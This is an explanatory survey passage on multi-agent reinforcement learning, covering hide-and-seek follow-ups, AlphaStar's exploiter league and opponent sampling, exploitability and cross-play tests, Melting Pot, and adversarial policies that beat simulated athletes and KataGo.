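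The shelter result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI acknowledges that even where the pretraining helped, it did not drastically improve final performance or learning speed. It suggests that the agents' skills were entangled, so the network could place a box precisely as part of hiding from seekers but could not use that ability separately, at least not after a small amount of further training. This is a guess about the network's internals that the tests do not check. The results still count against reading the six stages as progress towards general competence with tools, because they show that the agents had largely learned how to play this game against each other.

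### Later versions of the game

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the untrained network with a foundation model, a large network that has already learned from huge amounts of text and images. One hider played against one seeker, and the hider prepared the scene before the seeker took its turn. The agents saw only first-person video, which a neural network generated from the simulator's geometry, and they acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed what it had seen and done and added written lessons to its own "playbook", which it consulted in the next round.

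The hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, within 20 games, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, within 50. In 2019, the same strategies took 25 million and 100 million games. In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Chi and colleagues rightly warn against reading these figures as a ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to learn what a box does. A foundation model's training data already covers what ramps are for. It may also include accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which was widely reported, and in that case "discovery" is too strong a word. The foundation-model agents' main difficulty was carrying out a familiar idea through a camera and a few lines of code.

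Both sides revised their playbooks between rounds, so they did adapt to each other, but it is unclear how much this contributed to the gain. The same procedure also improved results in four other worlds where the agents faced no rival. Two dogs herding sheep went from 60 points out of 100 in the first round to 88.3 in the fourth, and a wheel loader moving rocks scored 30 in the first round, 0 in the second and 90.9 in the fourth. These numbers are noisy because each round had only one episode, but they suggest that reviewing one's own mistakes accounts for at least part of the gain.

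Earlier successors kept training from scratch and tried to make it more efficient. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a toy problem that shows why training can take so many samples. Player 1 has to win n rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row to earn anything, and a single loss or draw ends the game. With random play the chance of success is 1/3ⁿ, or 1 in 59,049 for ten rounds. But if training begins at the last round, where one win is enough, and moves back a round at a time, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to n.

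Their method, Subgame Automatic Curriculum Learning (SACL), applies the same idea to games where nobody knows the right order in advance. It stores situations that the agents have reached and starts many of the training games from them. A stored situation s gets the weight

w(s) = α · (average recent change in its estimated value)² + (variance between the two players' estimates)

where α sets the balance between the two terms. In a zero-sum game one player's estimate should be the exact negative of the other's, so, once the sign is reversed, any disagreement is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Situations with large weights are those where the agents still have something to learn. While the hiders are learning to build forts, for example, SACL favours starts in which a hider is already standing near a box.

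In the "quadrant" version of hide-and-seek, a simpler environment where the original sequence has four stages, SACL went through all four with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed. Because both teams were still learning, this suggests that much of the original training was spent finding long chains of actions by chance rather than waiting for the opponent to improve.

*SRL* (2023), which describes a system for spreading training over more than ten thousand processor cores, used the larger playground with random walls. It also lists four stages: chasing, forts, ramps and ramp locking. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) covers only 3.3 million steps. Hiders trained on the full task learned only to run away, while those trained on a series of staged levels learned to stay hidden for longer. The study was far too short to reach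 fort building, which OpenAI's hiders began only after about 6 billion steps, nearly two thousand times as many.

The early stages are thus repeatable, although the confirmation is not fully independent, because Yi Wu, one of the 2019 paper's seven authors, also co-wrote the SACL paper. Box surfing is less well confirmed. The 2023 versions end with ramp locking or earlier, and the evidence for the last two stages comes from OpenAI's own runs.

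### Would a fixed opponent have been enough?

The 2019 paper and its appendices don't report a run in which one team trained against a scripted or frozen opponent. It seems natural that such an opponent would have stopped the sequence, but this is an inference.

The inference is a good one for the sequence as a whole. Climbing a ramp helps seekers only when hiders are behind walls, and locking ramps away helps hiders only when seekers climb them, so a scripted opponent that only runs or chases would have given agents no reason to learn either strategy. Training against a frozen expert would probably have failed too, because the expert would have been far too strong for beginners. Hiders from the fourth stage lock the ramps and seal themselves in, so untrained seekers would have lost almost every step to them.

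The case is weaker for the individual skills, and there is evidence against it for ramp use. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports teaching the skill on a single desktop machine with no learning opponent. The method, VACL, starts with easy versions of a task. Once the agent masters one, VACL generates slightly different versions, gradually expanding to the full range. For ramp use, the first versions had the ramp already against the wall and the seeker beside it. The trained agents succeeded more than 90% of the time.

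Chen, Zhang and colleagues picked ramp use as the goal because OpenAI's agents had discovered it, and they chose the easy starting positions to suit that goal. Their result shows that a seeker can acquire the skill without a hider that learns, but not that anybody would have thought to teach it if OpenAI's agents had not discovered it first.

Box surfing is the case where it is hardest to tell whether the seekers needed opponents that kept learning. The hiders were locking ramps away by about 110 million games, and the seekers did not surf until 380 million. For the roughly 270 million games in between, the seekers faced broadly the same defence. The hiders were still learning during that time, and small changes in where they left the boxes may have helped the seekers discover surfing. But it is quite possible that training against a frozen copy of those hiders would have worked just as well,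 given seekers that could already climb ramps.

An experiment could settle whether the hiders had to keep learning for the seekers to discover box surfing. OpenAI released the code for its environments, so a team with enough computing power could train both sides until the hiders learned ramp defence, then stop updating the hiders and train the seekers for another few hundred million games. The team would compare this with training in which both sides keep learning. Each version would need several runs, since a discovery that takes 270 million games in one run may come much earlier or later in another by chance. If the seekers surfed about as often in both versions, a fixed opponent was enough to produce surfing, provided that opponent had first learned against a rival.

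## Exploiter agents in AlphaStar's league

In hide-and-seek, each team faced new problems only because the other team was trying to win. DeepMind's AlphaStar project, which trained agents to play StarCraft II, added agents trained only to find weaknesses in other agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call them exploiters in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their experiments indicate that exploiters made the main agents stronger and harder to beat, although records of human games helped more.

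### Why plain self-play struggles in StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources for buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and require different strategies. Players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building.

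Many strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of three Protoss units (Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals), each of which beats one of the others. Plain self-play is therefore prone to the cycling and forgetting described earlier. Some strategies are also easier to improve than others. The agent practises the easier ones more, so the rest look weaker than they are and it practises them even less.

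The other obstacle is exploration. At each step the agent chooses a type of action, the units that will carry it out, a target and the time of its next move, which makes about 10²⁶ possible choices. A game takes thousands of actions over roughly ten minutes, and the reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss comes only at the end. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries air units and handles them clumsily, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. An opponent with no defence against aircraft gives the agent a reason to build them, but doesn't make it easier to stumble on the long sequence of actions needed to build them and use them well.

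DeepMind used human replays to help with exploration and a league of opponents to deal with the cycles.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league had twelve learning agents: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the races. Over 44 days of training, the system regularly stored frozen copies of the agents, called players, and accumulated almost 900. Every agent started from a policy that imitated human replays. The three types of agent differed in which opponents they played, when their copies joined the league, and when they were reset to the imitation policy.

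| Role | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | When the agent restarts from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games); all past players (50%); past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or sometimes their past copies if it wins less than 20% of the time | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | Each time a copy joins |
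| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | With 25% probability each time a copy joins |

If there are no forgotten players or strong exploiters to practise against, the main agent spends that 15% of its games on self-play too.

A main agent has to do well against every opponent, but a main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can rely on a trick that would fail against most other players. League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. Main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter's strategy may be easy to beat once an opponent expects it.

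Restarting keeps the exploiters varied because each new attempt begins from broad human play instead of the strategy the exploiter last learned. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe a later attempt at Tencent to build a similar system with far less computing power. They calculate that, on average, AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days.

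A main agent could play up to 65% of its games against frozen players, but many players that joined the league were trained to beat the current main agents. The league resembles Policy-Space Response Oracles in this respect, except that its agents have different targets.

### Choosing the next opponent

Fictitious play would draw past players with equal probability, which wastes many games on opponents that almost always lose. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) instead. A learning agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

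P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The function f turns A's win rate x into a weight. The default is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives most games to the hardest opponents and none to an opponent that A always beats. A larger p concentrates the games further. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near A's own level.

Suppose A has three possible opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing each by the total of 1.07 gives the shares in the third column.

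| A's win rate | Equal sampling | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x), since they would otherwise lose most of their games and learn little from them.

The default rule matters most when an exploiter finds a rare weakness. Suppose a league has 900 players, and the main agent beats 899 of them 90% of the time but always loses to one exploiter. Under equal sampling, the main agent would meet that exploiter in one game out of 900, and fixing the weakness completely would raise its average win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the others have a combined weight of 8.99, so the agent meets the exploiter in about 10% of its PFSP games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as pushing the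 agent to beat everyone in the league, whereas equal sampling rewards a good average win rate.

### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each component by running smaller experiments that left some of them out. These ablations used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10¹⁰ steps. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% or 76% of games against the weaker agents, depending on which of the paper's two versions of the rating formula is used.

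The researchers also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, the expected result when each of two leagues plays the mixture of its players that does best against the other's chosen mixture. A league scores well if its players can exploit the other side without being easy to exploit. The scores were 6% for main agents alone, 35% with main exploiters added and 62% with both kinds of exploiter. The figure doesn't show which opposing league each percentage was measured against, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages.

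Both measures favour exploiters but may overstate their benefit. The limit of 10¹⁰ steps may apply to each agent rather than to the whole league, in which case the leagues with exploiters also used more computation. The Elo test may also have favoured them, because 20 of its 57 opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, and a league with its own league exploiters had practised against similar players.

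A separate ablation removed the exploiters and varied how the main agents chose their opponents.

| The main agent trains against | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Its current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half its current self | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column averages the agent's worst result over the course of training. Under plain self-play, some older version typically beat the current agent more than half the time, even though the agent was almost as strong overall as the one trained on the mixture. Most of the agent's strength therefore comes from playing against its current self, and adding games against frozen copies prevents most of the forgetting.

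In the study's closest comparison between learning and frozen opponents, agents that faced only frozen ones finished about 250 points behind agents trained by plain self-play. This doesn't test training against a fixed set of opponents, because the frozen set kept growing with copies of the agent.

The researchers used unchanging opponents in other ablations, because if the opponents had also been learning, a higher win rate might have meant only that they had become worse. They trained an agent against an equal mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters from the full run and varied only the learning algorithm. One version reached an average win rate of 49%, and two improvements raised this to 73% and then 82%. Letting the network that estimates the chance of winning see the opponent's side of the game during training had an even larger effect, since the win rate without it was only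 22%. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to beat a fixed set of strong opponents, but the paper doesn't report how these agents performed against others.

Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three agents in AlphaStar's full StarCraft II league, in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but that alone can't explain a ratio of 15,000 to 1. Newer main agents generally beat older ones, so their progress looked much more like steady improvement than cycling.

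The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents became more robust. This is plausible, especially since the main agents also beat more of 17 test strategies that were not used in their training. But a main exploiter had only 4 × 10⁹ steps, or about a day, to train before it restarted, while its target had been improving for weeks. Han and colleagues note that the main exploiters could rarely catch up late in training and suggest that the computing power should have been used elsewhere. The exploiters' falling success shows that exploits became hard to find in that time, but a longer search might still have found some.

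### Exploits and how the main agents answered them

The published results contain far more ratings than descriptions of individual exploits. The best example comes from Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, an interview with members of the team. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, showed the journalist a game in which AlphaStar left a deliberate gap in its defensive wall and plugged it with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals credited reinforcement learning in general and "especially" the exploiters, because an exploiter would probably slip through any imperfect wall.

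A scripted opponent that always ran for the gap could have taught the same defence if its programmer had thought of the attack. The exploiter looked for such attacks without a person having to list them. Human players also block gaps in walls with units, so this example is good evidence that exploiters taught a useful defence, but weak evidence that they taught an unforeseen one.

An earlier version of AlphaStar changed its style more visibly. According to DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, agents in the league at first favoured risky early attacks with Photon Cannons, defensive buildings that can be placed near an enemy base, or Dark Templars, which are invisible fighters. As counters appeared, agents dropped these attacks. Some built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, and others sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. Some agents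 in that version had the goal of beating one specific competitor, but DeepMind does not say which agents found the early attacks or the counters.

Han and colleagues give a clearer picture of attack and answer in their own system. They matched their main agent with exploiters that specialised in different Zerg strategies and counted the units it built:

- Against an early rush of Zerglings and Banelings, which are small, cheap ground units, it built the same units.
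- Against Lurkers, which attack from underground, it built more Overseers, which can detect them.
- Against Mutalisks, which fly, it built large numbers of Hydralisks, which can shoot upwards.

These are standard human counters, and neither side had to discover them from scratch. The researchers had first trained the specialised exploiters on human replays that featured the strategies in question. They had also written rules that nudged the main agent towards particular responses, such as preparing for Hydralisks after it saw enemy air units. The agent still had to learn to choose among the responses and carry them out.

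AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, and this limit also affected its strategies. Removing it lowered the agent's Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because the agent then learned mainly to perfect its control of individual units. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the restrictions, the agents often favoured one type of unit and won with a single perfectly executed attack. Training against a learning opponent was therefore not enough to guarantee varied strategies, which also depended partly on the rules of the interface.

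### How far human games shaped the strategies

DeepMind trained the imitation policy on 971,000 replays by players in the top 22%, then refined it on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the policy played better than about 84% of ranked players.

Human games continued to influence the agents during reinforcement learning. An agent received a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also received extra reward for following a plan taken from a human replay. The plan listed the first 20 units and buildings and recorded what else had appeared in the game. This kept agents using strategies they might otherwise have abandoned before learning to play them well.

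Ablations in the same simplified setting, without exploiters, show how much the agent depended on human data. Without it, the agent reached an Elo rating of only 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning starting from the imitation policy raised this to 1,020, adding the penalty for leaving human play raised it to 1,400, and adding the human plans raised it to 1,540. The penalty alone added 380 points, more than the 284 that the two kinds of exploiter together added later. A longer run without human data might have done better, but DeepMind thought there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, even with a diverse league.

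Exploiters were also tied to human play. They started from the imitation policy and were repeatedly reset to it, so they mainly explored variations on what people do. They were much less likely to find a strategy that began with twenty moves no human would make, even if it would have beaten every main agent.

Professional players found AlphaStar's play original. After losing to the January version, Wünsch said it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called the later version's play "unimaginably unusual" and credited the league. Both men advised the project, and Wünsch co-wrote the paper, so their opinions are informed but not independent. Han and colleagues examined replays of AlphaStar's games against people and found that in matches between two Zerg players, its Zerg agent built only four types of unit apart from workers and other support. The final version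 played only six such games, but the finding suggests that a diverse league can still produce a main agent with a narrow style.

### Cheaper and more varied exploiters

Han and colleagues first tried to copy AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack, either a Zergling rush or a push with Roaches, which are sturdier ground units. The whole league used few types of unit. Including exploiters was therefore not enough to keep the league producing new strategies.

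Part of the trouble was the restarts. AlphaStar's imitation policy was good enough for a restarted exploiter to become a threat again quickly. Tencent's was weaker, and its exploiters had less time to train, so they fell further and further behind the main agent. Han and colleagues made two changes to the exploiters:

- Some started from one of six imitation policies, each refined on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy.
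- Some continued from an earlier exploiter that won 20–50% of its games against the main agent, so it was already competitive but still had room to improve.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used a wider range of units, and the main agents trained with them were clearly stronger. The final system also used the hand-written rules and a method that kept each agent's new policy close to its recent ones. That method brought a large further gain, so the system's success can't be credited to exploiters alone.

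Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, tried to make each exploiter learn faster. An ordinary exploiter receives a reward only when the game ends. But the main agent carries its own running estimate of how well it is doing, and in a zero-sum game what is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. They therefore gave the exploiter the reward

r′ = r − αγ(1 − d) · max_a Q(s′, a)

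where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next situation and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of the long-run value of taking action a there. The value of d is 1 when the game is over and 0 otherwise, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how much the estimate counts. The exploiter then gets credit at once for putting the main agent in a position that the main agent itself rates as poor.

The weight α on the main agent's estimate has to be small, usually 0.01 or less in the larger games, because the estimate can be wrong. A blind spot is likely to be a position that the main agent rates too highly, so its estimate would steer exploiters away from the weakness they are supposed to find. In Connect 4, against a program that looked only three moves ahead, an agent that relied entirely on the opponent's estimate fell to an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. An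 agent that mixed a little of the estimate with the real result learned faster than an ordinary one.

The largest test used Ubisoft's fighting game *For Honor* and no human data. The main agent started from a policy that could beat the game's scripted fighter in at least 85% of duels. In a run of just over 100 hours, the new method produced 16 exploiters that beat their target at least 85% of the time, while the ordinary method produced 13. The main agent that trained with the new exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one that trained with ordinary exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues compared the best of several runs for each method, so the typical difference may be smaller.

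Each of these exploiters trained against a frozen copy of the main agent. As in Policy-Space Response Oracles, the copy could stay frozen during each round as long as the league updated it before the next.

### Games against people

In December 2018, the early version of AlphaStar beat Wünsch 5–0 and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, by the same score. Wünsch played Protoss, although he normally plays Zerg. Unlike human players, the agent could see all visible units on the map without moving a camera. Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use a camera, but it had trained for only seven days, so his win doesn't show that he had learned to exploit the system. In the December matches, DeepMind used a different league member for each game, so neither player had much chance to study one policy over several games.

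The version in the *Nature* paper used a camera and stricter action limits, and played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. All three reached Grandmaster, the top league, and their ratings placed them above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Tencent's system lost only one of 36 games against four highly ranked players, but it had no camera restriction, and two of the four were playing a race they don't specialise in.

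The Battle.net games tested AlphaStar against many people who had no part in its training, so they are much stronger evidence than a rating within its own league. But playing anonymously, which made the test fair, also protected the agent. DeepMind stopped an earlier round when the account's anonymity was compromised after 50 games, and spread the final round over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A player who could face the same frozen policy hundreds of times, as later attackers of Go programs did, would have had a much better chance of finding a weakness that the exploiters missed.

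## What tests against fixed opponents miss

AlphaStar's anonymous games did not test its worst case. An agent's worst result can be far below its average, even if the agent is much stronger than any human player.

### Average scores and the worst case

Researchers usually test an agent against a panel of opponents and report its average score. Suppose they test two agents this way in a symmetric game without draws. The table gives the share of games each agent wins against panel members A to E, and against F, a strategy that nobody thought to include.

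| | A | B | C | D | E | Panel average | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 93% | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| Agent 2 | 75% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 65% | 70% | 50% |

Agent 1 ranks far ahead of Agent 2 on the panel, but Agent 1 loses every game to F. If F is also Agent 2's hardest opponent, Agent 2 at least breaks even against every opponent.

The formal definition of exploitability captures this difference. In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be player 1's average payoff when both players use equilibrium policies. The exploitability of player 1's policy p is

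e(p) = v − min_q u₁(p, q)

where the minimum covers every policy q the opponent could use, whether or not it is in the panel. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0 in a symmetric game. Agent 1's exploitability is therefore 1, the maximum, and Agent 2's is 0.

Each opponent in a panel gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the worst possible opponent does at least as well against the agent. But Agent 1 averages 0.8 even against E, its hardest panel member, so the bound is −0.8, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. Adding F to the panel helps only if the tester looks at the lowest score rather than the average. In a panel of 100 where Agent 1 wins 95% on average against the other 99, F would lower the average only to 94%.

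Lanctot and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and is small enough for exact calculation. Policy-Space Response Oracles did better against a set of fixed players than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but fictitious play ended up with lower exploitability. (Their measure adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, that is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.)

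For games as large as Go or StarCraft, the practical substitute is to freeze the agent, train an attacker against it, and treat the attacker's result as a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. AlphaStar's training included such attackers, called exploiters, but the method can also test a finished agent.

### Partners from another training run

A simpler test is to pair an agent with a partner it did not train with. Lanctot and colleagues ran the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired each run's first player with every run's second player for 100 games. If D is the average total reward for pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss in reward is (D − O)/D. Lanctot and colleagues call the underlying problem joint-policy correlation.

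The experiments used three grid-world games in which each player sees only part of the map. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In the second game, players collect apples, and in the third, they try to reach a destination.

| Game | Reward, same run | Reward, different runs | Reported loss | Reported loss with varied training opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
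| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The last column is for agents trained with a parallel version of Policy-Space Response Oracles. The figures for the middle map don't quite match the paper's own averages, which give losses of 60.7% and 13.1%, but the pattern is clear either way. Agents that learned laser tag together had adapted to each other's habits and scored far less with an agent they hadn't trained with, even though it had learned the same game in the same way. In the other two games the players barely depend on each other, so changing who they played with hardly lowered their scores.

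The totals combine both players' points, so they don't show whose score fell because of the mismatch. In some games, the remedy lowered the scores agents earned with their own partners. In the destination game, agents trained with varied opponents earned 90.15 with their own partners, about 17% less than agents trained in the ordinary way.

All the policies were frozen before this test, so a fixed opponent can expose overfitting if it comes from outside the training run. Researchers now re-match pricing agents to check for the same problem.

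### Melting Pot

DeepMind built a public benchmark around the idea of testing agents with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios that call for skills such as trust, reciprocity and forgiveness. Under the protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), developers may train a population of agents on a game however they like. The tester then places some of those agents in the same game with unfamiliar players, sometimes alongside familiar ones. Because the agents already know the game, the test isolates how they handle players they haven't met.

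The designers trained the unfamiliar players with reinforcement learning, so they did not have to script each one. These players have their own habits, but they do not search for weaknesses in the agents under test. A good score therefore shows that an agent copes with these particular players, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in the worst case. The designers expect to add stronger players as learning methods improve, which should at least keep the panel from becoming outdated.

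Later work has used Melting Pot unevenly. *RPM* (2022), which proposes a training method meant to help agents deal with unfamiliar players, tested it with three training runs on one scenario from each of six games, a narrow sample of the scenarios available. *CoDreamer* (2024) found that agents which communicate and learn a model of their world beat a standard method on four Melting Pot tasks. The benchmark was built to test how agents deal with unfamiliar players, but *CoDreamer* left out those scenarios, so its result only covers cooperation among agents that trained together.

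### Winning without standing up

An opponent that learns can expose much worse failures. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested sumo wrestlers and other simulated athletes that Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues had trained by self-play. These agents had practised against random old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues froze them and trained new opponents against them for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The new opponents could observe a target's actions but not its network weights, and their reward depended only on whether they won.

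In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an attacker that took its place won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers fed the runner a constant, false reading of its opponent's position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, so it had evidently been falling because of what it observed. Against the normal blocker, the blinded runner did worse, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

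Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo contests, although they won 30–50% of penalty shootouts in some cases. Strange behaviour alone was therefore not enough to beat the runner, and the attacker had to learn which positions made it fall. Even a tester who had thought to script a motionless blocker would have concluded that the runner was robust.

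The method did not always work in sumo, where a wrestler loses if it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the attackers won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, less than normal opponents did. They did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because four-legged attackers have fewer joint positions to manipulate. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock off balance, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

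Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new attacker won at least as often as the first. The new attacker tripped the runner by lying in its path instead, so the retraining seems to have blocked the original trick. A runner retrained only on the attacker also lost the ability to deal with a normal blocker.

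### A weak Go player that beats KataGo

Those athletes were not especially capable, so it remained unclear whether a much stronger agent would have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

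The attacker started from random weights and played frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so training began with an older, weaker version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then repeated the whole procedure.

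The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

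The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Under the spinning-top picture described earlier, such cycles should be rare among very strong players. The attacker may not contradict that picture, because it is weak overall, but it shows that being near the top does not protect a player against weak, specialised opponents.

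KataGo is the clearest case against always preferring opponents that learn. It trained against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor without correcting its weakness to the ring attack. A new agent found that weakness by learning to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The attack emerged only after the researchers blocked the easier passing trick, but it also worked on the original program, so the weakness predated that fix.

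Wang and colleagues also tried several hand-written attacks. One of them, playing White, won almost half its games against the original KataGo, but none worked well after the passing rule was added. KataGo was not the only vulnerable system. Wang and colleagues cite independent work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero and won 65% of games at 800 visits.

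A tester doesn't have to train an attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained policy makes errors, without doing any training of its own. MADRID still uses the target's failures to guide its search, which a fixed panel of opponents cannot do.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked well against the known attack. A network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

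In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two more ambitious repairs. The table shows ring attackers trained or retrained after each repair.

| Target | Repair | Attacker's win rate | Target's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 network | Practice from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 network | More of the same practice | 65% | 4,096 |
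| May 2024 network | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Specially retrained network | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New transformer network | Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

These rates depend heavily on search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in that network by getting it to needlessly give away two stones, which a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but weakened as KataGo searched more.

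The nine-round repair alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. The final version was harder to beat, but a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train its target.

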